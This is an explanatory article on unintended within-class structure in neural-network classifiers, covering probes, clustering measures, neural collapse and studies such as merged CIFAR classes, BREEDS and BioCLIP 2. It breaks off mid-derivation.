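# Unintended within-class structure in neural-network classifiers

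## What does it mean for a classifier to separate examples that share a label?

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to classify photographs of skin lesions as "benign" or "malignant". In one hidden layer, the network's activations for benign photographs with a brightly coloured patch are separate from those for benign photographs without one, although the labels don't record patches.

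A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For images, sound and text, it is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers are called weights. To build one, people collect examples and label each with its correct category. Examples with the same label form a class. Training then adjusts the weights to make the network's answers agree with the labels. It does this by lowering the average loss over all the examples, where the loss for each example is a number that falls as the network assigns more probability to the correct label. At every step, training computes the gradient, which records how much the loss would change if each quantity in the network rose slightly, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight whose entry in the gradient is zero does not change.

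A neural network does its arithmetic in layers. Those between input and output are the hidden layers, and each turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations. For a given input, that list is the layer's representation of the input. A list of two numbers is a point on a plane, and a list of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. Saying that two groups of photographs "lie apart" in a layer is a claim about the distances between such points. The last hidden layer is called the penultimate layer because only the readout follows it. The readout is a linear map that produces one score per class. It computes z = Wh + b, where h is the penultimate layer's representation, W a table of weights, b a list of constants and z the list of scores. A fixed formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities.

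A subclass is a finer group within a class, defined by a property that the training labels do not mention. *Class Introspection* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that tells apples from oranges. The data may well contain apples of two colours, but if the only labels are "apple" and "orange", the training signal does not include the apples' colour. Sohoni and colleagues formalise this by giving every example an observed label and an unobserved one, which names its subclass and determines the observed label. The loss contains only the observed label. A sub-cluster, by contrast, is a group of nearby representations within one class. It may coincide with a subclass that somebody has thought of, such as red apples, or it may match no group that anyone has named.

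### What the loss leaves free

Suppose the apple classifier has a penultimate layer of two neurons and a single score, high for apples and low for oranges. A red apple has the representation (3, 1) and a green apple (3, -1). With readout weights of (1, 0), the red apple's score is 1 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 3, and the green apple's is 1 × 3 + 0 × (-1) = 3. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, a score of 3 corresponds to a probability of about 0.95 for "apple" and a loss of about 0.049 for both apples. The loss would be the same if the two apples had the representations (3, 50) and (3, -50).

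The gradient does not depend on colour either. With respect to the representation, it is the prediction error (0.95 - 1, or about -0.047) times the readout weights, or (-0.047, 0). The first entry pushes both apples towards a higher score. The second is zero, so the loss does not push the red and green apples closer together or further apart.

Training also adjusts the readout weights, and might in principle give the second coordinate some weight. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) shows that the gradient for the readout weights is the prediction error times the representation. The red apple contributes -0.047 × (3, 1) and the green apple -0.047 × (3, -1). If there are equally many red and green apples, the second entries cancel in the sum and the weight on colour stays at zero. With three red apples for every green one, and oranges at zero on the second coordinate,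 the second entries no longer cancel. The next training step then gives redness a small positive weight, so colour starts to affect the classifier's answer.

The second coordinate can still change when its gradient is zero. Both coordinates depend on the same weights in the earlier layers, so an update that raises the first can shift the second. Other influences, such as penalties on large weights and neural collapse, may also change it. Neural collapse is the tendency of a class's penultimate representations to shrink towards a single point late in training.

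The toy case carries over exactly to a real classifier with two classes, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores. With 768 neurons in the penultimate layer, one direction affects the answer and the other 767 do not. The toy case carries over less well to networks with many classes. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) examine an image classifier with 768 penultimate neurons and 1,000 classes, and point out that a readout of that size can respond to movement in every direction, so there may be no direction that leaves all the scores unchanged. They add that the network's confidence, meaning its highest probability, is still a single number, so around any one input there are 767 directions in which a tiny movement leaves it unchanged. The same holds for the loss on one example. This is a weak kind of freedom, since it holds for any single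 number computed smoothly from 768 others, and the directions differ from input to input. In such a network, extra structure within a class is probably best thought of as having a small effect on the loss rather than none.

Alain and Bengio (2016) make the same point in terms of information in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The answer to a yes-or-no question about a photograph contains at most one bit of information, and the photograph contains far more. Layers can lose information about the input but never add any, so anything a hidden layer encodes about the colour of an apple was already in the pixels. Cross-entropy pushes the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, which means that a flat boundary can divide them, but it doesn't determine what happens to the remaining information.

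Structure of this sort is "unintended" only in the sense that the training objective does not require it. The word does not imply error or harm. A classifier that separates red apples from green ones can still label every apple correctly, and its designers might be pleased to learn of the separation. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, use a narrower term, "overlearning", for attributes that are outside the objective and also sensitive for privacy or bias reasons, so the potential for harm is part of their definition. One of their examples is fairly harmless. They trained a network to distinguish indoor scenes from outdoor ones, then trained a second network to identify the specific type of scene from the first network's last hidden layer. The second network was right 31% of the time, compared with 1.4% for guessing. The indoor-outdoor label alone cannot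 explain this, because ruling out about half of the scene types would only roughly double the chance of guessing correctly.

### Decodable, clustered, used

Saying that a network "has learned" the colour of apples can mean that colour is decodable from the representation, that the apples form distinct sub-clusters by colour, or that the network uses colour to reach its answer. Much of the confusion about hidden structure comes from conflating these meanings.

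A property is decodable if a second, simple model can predict it from the representation. Researchers usually train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on frozen representations to do this. Alain and Bengio, who proposed probes as a general tool, compare them to thermometers because they measure the network without altering it. High accuracy on new examples is evidence that the representation contains the information. Low accuracy is harder to interpret because the property may be absent, or the probe may be too simple to extract it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

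A property can be decodable even if the examples don't form clusters. Suppose the apples span every stage of ripeness, so that the second coordinate runs evenly from -1 for the greenest to 1 for the reddest. A probe that checks whether this coordinate is above zero separates the redder half from the greener half perfectly, yet the points form one continuous band. Sub-clusters require something like a gap, or at least a sparser region between two dense ones.

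In real networks too, a layer where a linear probe decodes subclasses well is not always one where they form distinct clusters. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, studied a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, trained on broad classes made by grouping subclasses at random. At each layer they examined, they trained a linear probe to predict the subclasses and separately measured how well the groups found by a clustering algorithm matched them. Both measures generally improved with depth, but probe accuracy rose almost steadily, while the match between clusters and subclasses rose and fell, even among layers of the same block.

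Representations can form clusters according to a property that the network does not use. A network uses information if altering that information changes its output. Suppose the red apples cluster tightly around (3, 1) and the green ones around (3, -1), with readout weights (1, 0) as before. Changing the second coordinate of a red apple's representation from 1 to -1 leaves the score at 3, so the network does not use colour. With readout weights of (1, 0.5), the same change would lower the score from 3.5 to 2.5, so the network would use colour, even though it would still classify the fruit as an apple. Those weights would also make colour affect the score in the unbroken band of ripening apples, so a network can use a property that does not form clusters.

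Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found information that could be decoded from a vision transformer but that the network did not use. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and carries a representation of each patch through its layers. They trained theirs to count one to ten black shapes on an empty background. In the final layer, a linear probe could recover the total count from a single patch containing a shape with more than 90% accuracy, yet replacing that patch's representation with the corresponding one from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but the same swap could change an answer of one to two, or two to one. The evidence comes from one network and 20 pairs of images, and the count is the label itself, so the experiment can't show how common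 unused subclass information is. It does show that a probe's accuracy is not enough to establish that a network uses the information. Barez and colleagues make the general point that a representation can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step uses. Testing whether a network uses information requires an intervention, such as removing or replacing it.

Researchers use different tools to support claims about clusters. The simplest is k-means, which divides points into a number of groups, k, that the researcher chooses. According to EPFL's *k-means* page, the algorithm places k centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Each round lowers the total squared distance between points and their centres or leaves it the same. The method returns k groups even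 if the data contain no clusters, so with k = 2 it would cut the band of ripening apples in half.

The silhouette score measures how well such a division separates the points. scikit-learn's *silhouette_score* page defines a as a point's average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b as its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b - a) / max(a, b), and the overall score is the mean across all points. Scores range from -1 to 1, with values near zero where clusters overlap. An apple that lies on average 0.1 from the other apples of its colour and 2 from those of the other colour scores 0.95. The evenly filled band, cut at its midpoint, has a mean score of about 0.63, which is fairly high even though the data has no gap.

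t-SNE and UMAP are methods for drawing pictures. They place high-dimensional points on a plane, or in some other space of few dimensions, in such a way that points which were close neighbours tend to remain so. de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, defend such pictures as a source of hypotheses, and compare them to microscopes and telescopes. But squeezing hundreds of dimensions into two usually sacrifices information and distorts the original distances, and they warn that a visual impression can be "misleading, yet hard to overcome". An island on a UMAP plot is a reason to go back to the full representation and measure.

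## Should training erase differences within a class?

Training may bring red and green apples together in the penultimate layer, even if the loss does not depend on colour and so seems not to push them together. The best reason to expect this comes from the last part of training, after the network has stopped making mistakes on the training examples. The loss is still above zero at that point, so the weights keep changing.

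Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens to the penultimate layer during this phase, for three network architectures and seven standard datasets. They found four changes that occur together, and named them neural collapse:

- Variability collapse (NC1): the representations of each class shrink towards their mean.
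- Symmetrical means (NC2): the class means end up equally far from their common centre and at equal angles to one another. Three classes would form an equilateral triangle.
- Alignment (NC3): the readout weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's mean.
- Nearest mean (NC4): the network's answer is whichever class has the closest mean.

Only variability collapse concerns differences within a class. If it were complete, every apple in the training set would have the same representation, and no probe or clustering algorithm could separate red apples from green ones.

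Researchers measure variability collapse with a number that they also call NC1:

NC1 = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

C is the number of classes. Σ_W is the within-class covariance, which describes how far examples stray from the mean of their own class. Σ_B is the between-class covariance, which describes how far the class means lie from the overall mean:

Σ_W = the average, over classes c and the examples i in each, of (h_i − μ_c)(h_i − μ_c)ᵀ

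Σ_B = the average, over classes c, of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

Here h_i is the representation of example i, μ_c is the mean representation of class c, and μ_G is the mean over all examples. ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so each product is a square table with one row and one column per neuron. † is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ_B in the directions where the class means differ and gives zero in all other directions. Tr adds the entries on the diagonal. With a single neuron, the expression reduces to the variance within classes divided by the variance between them and by C.

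NC1 can fall sharply during training. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained plain networks with six hidden layers for 300 epochs, or passes through the training data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, NC1 in the last hidden layer fell from 21.3 before training to 0.034 after. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, it fell from 48.1 to 0.0013.

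### Why theory predicts a merger

The usual explanation is the unconstrained features model. It treats the penultimate representations as numbers that training can set directly, as if the earlier layers were flexible enough to put any example anywhere. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, write the model out for the squared-error loss, which penalises the squared difference between the scores and their targets. Training then minimises

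(1/2N) ‖WH + b1ᵀ − Y‖² + (λ_W/2) ‖W‖² + (λ_H/2) ‖H‖² + (λ_b/2) ‖b‖²

over W, H and b. N is the number of examples, and H has one column for each example's representation. W and b are the readout's weights and constants, 1ᵀ is a row of ones that copies b to every example, and Y holds the target scores. The double bars with a square mean the sum of all squared entries, and the λs set the strength of the penalties.

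Their proof that each class must collapse replaces all the representations in any one class with the class mean. This cannot raise the first term, because the squared error of an average score is never more than the average of the squared errors. Unless the representations were already identical, the penalty on H falls, because the squared length of their average is less than their average squared length. An arrangement with any difference within a class therefore can't be the best one.

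Merging the apples at (3, 1) and (3, -1) into (3, 0) leaves their score at 3 and cuts each squared length from 10 to 9. The fit to the labels doesn't improve, so the whole gain comes from the penalty on the size of the representations. Ordinary training has no such penalty. It usually has weight decay, which penalises large weights throughout the network and so restrains the representations only indirectly. How much keeping colour adds to a real network's penalty then presumably depends on how easily the earlier layers can remove it, and the model has no earlier layers.

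The model's formula does not include the inputs, so it predicts the same collapse whether a class contains one variety of apple or a mixture of apples and lorries.

### Ten kinds of photograph, five labels

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether the inputs make no difference. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. The pairs follow the order of the classes in the dataset and ignore visual similarity. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on the five merged labels, so the original classes became subclasses. NC1 and the corresponding measure of symmetry between the means both fell, as neural collapse predicts.

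Yang and colleagues next computed the average squared distance between representations within each subclass and between each pair of subclasses. Under complete collapse, an airplane would lie as close to a dog, which had the same label, as to another airplane. The published version of the paper shows these distances at epochs 20, 120, 240 and 350. Distances within a subclass shrank first. Distances between two subclasses with the same label shrank later and stayed larger. At epoch 350, with no training errors left, airplanes were still clearly closer to each other than to dogs. The layer had first arranged the photographs into ten groups by content, and then into five groups by label, with two sub-clusters inside each.

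More training did not remove the sub-clusters, which were still visible after 1,000 epochs in both the distances and the paper's t-SNE plot of one merged class. Sohoni and colleagues had linked separation within a class to differences in accuracy between its subclasses, but here the subclasses separated without differing in accuracy.

To find out how much of the original labelling survived, Yang and colleagues tried to reconstruct it from the representations alone:

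1. They used t-SNE to reduce each training image's penultimate representation to two numbers.
2. Within each merged class, they ran k-means on those pairs of numbers with k = 2, which gave ten groups in total.
3. They treated the ten groups as labels and trained a linear classifier to predict them from the full representations.
4. They scored this classifier on the CIFAR-10 test images against the original ten classes. Because the groups have no names, they tried every way of matching groups to classes and kept the best.

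The classifier was right more than 93% of the time, close to the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels from the start. Someone who knew only an image's merged label and guessed between the two original labels would be right about half the time. With 2,000 test images per merged class, keeping the best match would raise the score of a random split by only about one percentage point.

Although t-SNE can exaggerate gaps, it is unlikely to explain this result, because an artificial gap would not be expected to separate airplanes from dogs. However, the procedure uses the fact that every class contains exactly two subclasses, a number that a real investigator would have to estimate.

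Airplanes and dogs also look nothing alike, and few real labels cover such dissimilar things. CIFAR-100 has 20 official broad classes of five subclasses each, such as aquatic mammals, which include beavers and dolphins. When Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on these broad labels, only some of the subclasses separated. Bicycles and motorcycles overlapped but were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also overlapped, while the three other invertebrates in their class were more distinct. When the researchers instead merged the hundred classes into 20 at random, the subclasses separated much more clearly. The evidence is a handful of t-SNE plots, so it supports only a rough ordering, but it does suggest that the 93% is a poor guide to what happens under a sensible label like "apple".

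A synthetic experiment in the paper's appendix supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues generated eight clouds of 500 random points, merged them in pairs under four labels, and trained a small network with one hidden layer. They divided the average squared distance between subclasses that share a label by the average squared distance within a subclass, so a ratio of 1 means no sub-clusters. The ratio was higher with more input dimensions and more hidden neurons, but weight decay did not affect it. When they deliberately generated some pairs of clouds close together, those pairs separated in the hidden layer only if they were different enough initially.

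They also did the reverse of merging, splitting each CIFAR-10 class into two at random and training on the resulting 20 labels. Early in training, the representations moved towards ten groups. By the end, they had separated by label, but the two halves of each original class were still closer to each other than to the other classes.

*Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) mainly reports experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks trained on these specific classes came close to their best accuracy on broad categories within the early epochs and learned the finer distinctions later. The order was reversed in the merged CIFAR-10 experiment, where the finer grouping came first. The two findings are compatible if early training follows visual similarity, because a broad category such as animals is visually coherent and "airplane or dog"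 is not. The paper describes the end of training as the stage that removes relations between classes from the layer. In the experiment with split labels, those relations had faded by the last measurement but had not disappeared.

Yang and colleagues found the same sub-clusters in a DenseNet-121, another widely used image classifier, but not in a VGG network, an older and simpler design. From early in the VGG network's training, images from two subclasses with the same label were about as close to each other as images from the same subclass, as the unconstrained features model predicts. Yang and colleagues do not explain why the networks differ. They also trained the ResNet-18 with nine combinations of weight decay and learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and some gave much stronger sub-clusters than others. One of the nine never reached a low training error, and two others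 ended slightly above zero, so the nine networks were not all at the same stage of training.

### How a collapsed class can have two parts

NC1 can be very small even in a layer with obvious sub-clusters, because it measures the spread within a class relative to the distance between classes and does not compare the parts of a class with each other.

Suppose a layer has one neuron and there are two classes, with means at 10 and -10. Each class consists of two equally large sub-clusters, 0.1 above and 0.1 below its mean, and the points in each sub-cluster have a standard deviation of 0.01. The variance within a class is 0.1² + 0.01² = 0.0101. The variance between the class means is 10² = 100. With C = 2,

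NC1 = (1/2) × 0.0101 / 100 ≈ 0.00005

This is less than a twentieth of the lowest value that Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto measured, so by the usual standard the layer has collapsed thoroughly, and each class would look like a single dot on a plot of the whole layer. Yet the sub-clusters are 0.2 apart, or 20 of their own standard deviations, so a threshold at the class mean would separate them without error.

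A class with no sub-clusters can have the same NC1, since a single bell-shaped cloud with a standard deviation of about 0.1005 also has a variance of 0.0101. NC1 therefore can't show whether sub-clusters exist. A lower value doesn't help either. If training shrinks the offset to 0.001 and the spread to 0.0001, NC1 drops to about 0.000000005, but the sub-clusters are still 20 standard deviations apart. Only a value of exactly zero would rule them out along this axis, and training approaches zero without reaching it.

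Some evidence from trained networks suggests that collapse does more than shrink each class uniformly. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto also computed the correlations between neurons within each class, which uniform shrinking would leave unchanged. They randomly split every class into halves and compared a summary of the correlations in each half. As NC1 fell, the difference between the halves grew by 14 to 242 times its initial amount, depending on the dataset. This is not evidence of sub-clusters, because random halves contain the same mixture of subclasses. Many neurons had also gone silent for entire classes, which distorts correlations. The difference still grew on all four datasets after a correction for the silent neurons, though on CIFAR-100 the correction left only 161 of 4,096 neurons.

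NC1 has a second limitation, which may matter more in practice. Add another neuron to the example, and place the sub-clusters of the first class at (10, 5) and (10, -5) and those of the second at (-10, 5) and (-10, -5), again with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each direction. The class means are now (10, 0) and (-10, 0), so they differ only on the first axis. The pseudo-inverse of Σ_B is 0.01 on that axis and zero on the second, and the zero cancels everything that happens there:

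NC1 = (1/2) × (0.0001 × 0.01 + 25.0001 × 0) = 0.0000005

The gap between the sub-clusters is 50 times wider than before, yet NC1 is about a hundred times smaller, and moving the sub-clusters to ±500 would not change NC1. NC1 measures variation only in directions where the class means differ, and C class means differ in at most C − 1 directions. The penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 neurons, so with five labels NC1 measures variation in at most four directions out of 512. The unconstrained features model predicts that differences within a class disappear in every direction, because of its penalty on H, so a low NC1 confirms only a small part of that prediction.

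Other measures count every direction. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, divide the variance within classes by the total variance, which gives 25.0002 / 125.0002, or 0.2, for the two-neuron example. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) objects that plain within-class variance penalises a network for variation that does not affect its classifier's scores. That objection is fair if the purpose is to judge the classifier, but the directions that leave the scores unchanged are an obvious place to look for hidden structure. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) reports variation within species in such directions, at right angles to the differences between species.

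### How far ordinary training goes

Many classifiers never reach the thorough collapse discussed so far. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) highlights how widely the original 2020 measurements varied. The ratio of within-class to between-class variance was around 0.0001 for handwritten digits, the easiest task, but above 1 for a reduced version of ImageNet. A ratio above 1 means that examples of one class are more spread out than the class means.

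*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked NC1 on four datasets that researchers often use to study subclasses, two of photographs (birds and celebrities) and two of text. NC1 fell during the first few epochs, then stayed roughly level, and did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. In *The Sign Code* (2026), Göring, Zhang and colleagues trained plain networks of many widths and depths for 80 epochs on photographs of house numbers, and NC1 stayed above 1 for most of them. Assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean was correct at most 60 to 70% of the time, compared with about 80% for the networks themselves, so the nearest-mean property had not appeared either.

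One explanation is that training can lower its objective without tightening the classes. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, point out that halving the readout weights and doubling the representations leaves every score the same but reduces the penalty on the readout weights. This improves the objective but only rescales the points. When they fixed the length of both the representations and the readout weights and adapted the loss accordingly, their networks came within 5% of ideal collapse on the measures they used. Training time also matters. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) analyses the timing of collapse separately from the convergence of the training loss, so a network whose loss has levelled off may still be far from collapse.

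These results weaken the case against sub-clusters, because many working classifiers retain plenty of variation within each class. But they are not evidence for sub-clusters, since a class with a high NC1 may be one broad cloud with no sub-clusters in it.

The amount of collapse can also depend on which examples are measured. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) found that a ResNet-18 that collapsed on the CIFAR-10 training images did not collapse on the test images. In several settings, more collapse on the training set was associated with worse performance on new data. Galanti and colleagues, as Yang and colleagues note, found instead that collapse does carry over to new examples. Until this disagreement is settled, a low NC1 on the training set is weak evidence of how a network will arrange new images.

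### Putting the input back into the theory

In recent work, Wu and Mondelli derive variability collapse for a network that has to compute its representations from the data, without assuming that it can put any example anywhere. The network has a very wide first layer, a narrower second layer that supplies the representation, and a linear readout. They show that when the readout is well behaved and training has nearly converged, each example's representation is the sum of two parts. The first depends only on the readout and the example's label, so it is identical for every member of a class. The second is a remainder whose total size is bounded in terms of the remaining loss and gradient. They also prove that gradient descent with very small steps reaches points where both the loss and the gradient are small, so the remainder is small too.

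Everything that distinguishes a red apple from a green one has to be in the remainder. Because the limit covers all directions, it eventually excludes wide gaps like the one between (10, 5) and (10, -5). But it restricts only the remainder's size, not its shape, so two sub-clusters at ±0.1 satisfy it as well as a single cloud of the same variance.

Hong and Ling also take the data into account. According to the summary in *CÆNL* (2026), they show that the conditions for collapse in shallow networks depend on the architecture and the data's signal-to-noise ratio, and that a network can collapse and still do badly on new examples when the signal is weak. Wu and Mondelli object that this analysis penalises the size of the representations, whereas ordinary training penalises the weights. The penalty on representations also removed the apples' colour in the unconstrained features model, so the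 objection bears on whether subclasses should merge.

Neither theory describes how the remaining variation is arranged. Yang and colleagues describe it for one simple case. They prove that gradient descent on a one-hidden-layer network can produce separate clusters for two subclasses that share a label.

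## In which networks has it been found, and what makes it stronger?

Researchers have found separation within classes in image classifiers of several designs, from small networks trained on CIFAR to a large model trained on 214 million photographs of living things. The strength of the separation varies greatly. The best-supported influence is the make-up of the class, with subclasses that look nothing alike separating much more clearly than subclasses that resemble each other. The evidence on data, network design and training settings is harder to interpret because most comparisons changed several things at once.

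### What the class contains

The experiments with merged CIFAR classes suggested this influence, but only in a handful of plots. Nguyen and Kornblith measured it with BREEDS, a set of benchmarks that combines ImageNet's specific classes into broad ones. BREEDS groups things only if they share some visual features, unlike WordNet, the hierarchy behind ImageNet's labels, which groups umbrellas and roofs as "coverings". Nguyen and Kornblith used three BREEDS datasets, one with 13 classes of all kinds, one with 17 classes of living things and one with 26 classes of non-living things. Each class had four subclasses, and the networks trained only on the class labels.

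They then tried to recover the subclasses from validation images, which the networks had not trained on:

1. They took each image's representation in a given layer and rescaled it to length one.
2. Within each class, they applied Ward clustering. This method starts with every image as its own cluster and keeps merging the two clusters whose union adds least to the total squared distance from the cluster centres.
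3. They stopped at four clusters, or at a multiple of four up to 40, to allow for structure finer than the subclasses.
4. They compared the clusters with the true subclasses, using purity and adjusted mutual information (AMI).

Purity is the share of images that belong to the most common subclass in their cluster. AMI measures how much an image's cluster reveals about its subclass. It is corrected for chance, so random clusters score near 0, and a perfect match scores 1.

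Subclasses that naturally belonged together were hard to recover. In a preliminary test on the penultimate layer of a VGG-16, purity was between 0.36 and 0.38 on all three datasets. This is a weak result because ImageNet has 50 validation images for each specific class, so four random groups of equal size would already score about 0.31.

Nguyen and Kornblith next took the dataset with 13 classes and randomly reassigned its 52 subclasses, four to each class. AMI rose strongly in both a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50, with the largest gains near the end of each network. The same thing happened when they shuffled the dataset of living things. This is the cleanest comparison in the literature on within-class structure, because the photographs, network designs and number of subclasses stayed the same. Shuffling also lowered accuracy, from 92.2% to 88.3% for the ResNet-50 and from 86.3% to 76.5% for the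 VGG-16, so the clearer clusters did not come from better-performing networks.

Their tentative explanation is that a network can recognise birds by features that most birds share, but no such features exist for a class that mixes parrots with armchairs. The simplest solution may then be to recognise each subclass separately and combine the results.

In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) compared small networks trained on two broad labels with small networks trained on the specific labels beneath them, and scored both on the broad task. On CIFAR-10 images, training on the specific labels consistently improved accuracy when the broad classes were mixed, such as cats and trucks against dogs and cars, but never when they were natural, such as animals against vehicles. The mixed task requires a boundary between cats and dogs, which telling animals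 from vehicles does not. They did not look for sub-clusters, so their result only indirectly supports the idea that mixed classes make the subclasses part of the task.

Some subclasses can also be much more distinct than others within one network. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021), in *Intraclass clustering*, trained a ResNet on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100 and searched it for single neurons that distinguish one subclass from the rest of its class. The most distinct subclass was rockets, which share a label with lawn mowers, streetcars, tanks and tractors. During training, one neuron's values for rockets moved away from its values for the other vehicles, as they would if it had been trained to detect rockets. Rays, which share a label with other fish, were the median subclass and much less distinct. Very few of the 100 subclasses were nearly as distinct as rockets. Rockets look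 unlike tractors, which agrees with the BREEDS result, but Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer did not test whether visual similarity explains the ranking.

### Whether different training runs find the same clusters

Nguyen and Kornblith trained each network three times from different random starting weights. AMI at each layer was very similar across the three runs, but the clusters themselves often contained different images. They measured this with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on whether two clusterings agree about putting pairs of images together or apart. The index is 0 for unrelated clusterings and 1 for identical ones, and it was low for most layers.

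The exception was the last few layers of networks trained on shuffled classes, where the runs agreed much more. The clusters in these layers also best matched the true subclasses.

If many natural classes form a continuous cloud, we would expect low agreement. A clustering algorithm has to cut the cloud somewhere, and a small difference between runs can move the cut, as it could in the band of ripening apples. The clusters from one run of such a network therefore describe the data poorly, even if some look meaningful.

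### Does more training data make it stronger?

*BioCLIP 2* describes a model of the same name. Its training set has 214 million images and 952,000 labels, most of them species. The labels don't record whether an animal is young or adult, male or female, so these groups are unlabeled subclasses of a species.

BioCLIP 2 has no ordinary readout. A second network, the text encoder, turns each species' name and its place in the biological classification into a list of numbers. Training then makes a photograph's representation match the text of its own label better than the text of other labels. For one photograph the loss is

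loss = −log [ exp(z · c_s / τ) / Σ_k exp(z · c_k / τ) ]

Here z is the photograph's representation, c_s is the text vector for its species, and the sum runs over all the species being compared. The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes good matches from poor ones. This loss is cross-entropy with text vectors in place of readout weights, so the model is close enough to a classifier for comparing the two to be useful.

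The researchers trained versions of the network on 1, 10, 50 and 214 million images, then tested them on photographs of juvenile and adult animals, and of male and female birds. With more training data, a classifier trained to recognise species from one variant, such as juveniles, became better at recognising the same species from the other. Juveniles also became easier to tell from adults, although one might expect the first improvement to make this harder.

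Two measures describe what happened in the representation. The explained-variance ratio, ρ, asks whether the variants of a species differ in the same directions as the species themselves:

ρ = ‖UᵀD‖² / ‖D‖²

Each column of D is the difference between two variants, such as the average adult minus the average juvenile of one species. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the differences between species. The ratio ρ is therefore the share of the variant differences' total squared length that lies in the species directions. If species differ only along the first axis and adults differ from juveniles by (3, 4), then ρ = 9/25 = 0.36.

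As the data grew, ρ fell, so the differences between variants became closer to perpendicular to the differences between species. The fall is more informative than a low value alone, because in 768 dimensions even a random direction would have a ρ of only about 0.026 if U covered 20 species.

The Fisher discriminant ratio (FDR) measures how well two variants separate:

FDR = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / (σ_A² + σ_B²)

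μ_A and μ_B are the mean representations of the two variants, and σ_A and σ_B are their standard deviations. Suppose the red apples centre on (3, 1) and the green ones on (3, -1), with a standard deviation of 0.5 each. The FDR is 4 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 8. Now move the centres to (3, 0.5) and (3, -0.5) and reduce the standard deviations to 0.1. The centres are only half as far apart, but the FDR rises to 1 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 50.

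Something similar happened in BioCLIP 2. The FDR rose with the amount of data, but a graph in the paper's appendix shows that the variants' centres moved closer together. The ratio rose because the spread around each centre shrank faster than the distance between the centres. Juveniles and adults became easier to separate, but the result is compatible with a class that is contracting.

#### How much of this came from species training?

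BioCLIP 2 started from the weights of CLIP, a general model already trained on a very large collection of images and captions from the web. Web captions often mention puppies or male birds, so CLIP may have learned to represent age and sex from text that named them. The NeWT benchmark contains 164 two-way tasks about photographs of nature, covering appearance, behaviour and other matters. Simple classifiers trained on CLIP's frozen representations averaged 83.4% on these tasks, compared with 89.1% for BioCLIP 2. Guessing would score about 50%, so CLIP already had roughly 85% of BioCLIP 2's advantage over guessing on this benchmark.

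Training for BioCLIP 2 also included general image-caption pairs alongside the species data, to preserve what CLIP had learned. Each run used 10–20% as many of these pairs as biological images, with 26 million pairs in the largest run, so larger runs had more captions as well as more species labels. A smaller experiment on about 10 million biological images suggests that the pairs matter little, at least for NeWT, where accuracy was 83.8% without them and 84.2% with them. But both versions started from CLIP, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of species training from what the model inherited from CLIP.

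Structure of this kind can arise without species labels. In *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images*, Markoff, Bengtson and Ørsted (2026) applied DINOv3, a vision model trained on images without human labels, to photographs of 60 species from automatic wildlife cameras. When they divided the images into more clusters than there were species, some clusters matched an animal's age, sex or coat. DINOv3 also grouped the photographs by species better than BioCLIP 2 and two general image-and-text models did. Across all the clustering methods they tried, DINOv3 averaged 0.817 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other three models scored between 0.597 and 0.652.

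The network could have inherited the structure from CLIP, but that doesn't explain why the structure became clearer with more species data. Part of the reason might be that a model trained on more animal photographs learns more about animal bodies, whatever the labels. A better test would be to train the same network from random weights on species labels alone, using datasets of several sizes.

#### What the theorem explains

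*BioCLIP 2* offers a theorem about why the variation survives. Write a photograph's representation as μ_s + δ, where μ_s is the text vector of its species and δ is whatever is particular to this photograph. If δ is small and the species are well separated, the main way in which δ affects the loss is through

δᵀ [ (1/2τ²) (Σ_k w_k μ_k μ_kᵀ − μ_s μ_sᵀ) ] δ

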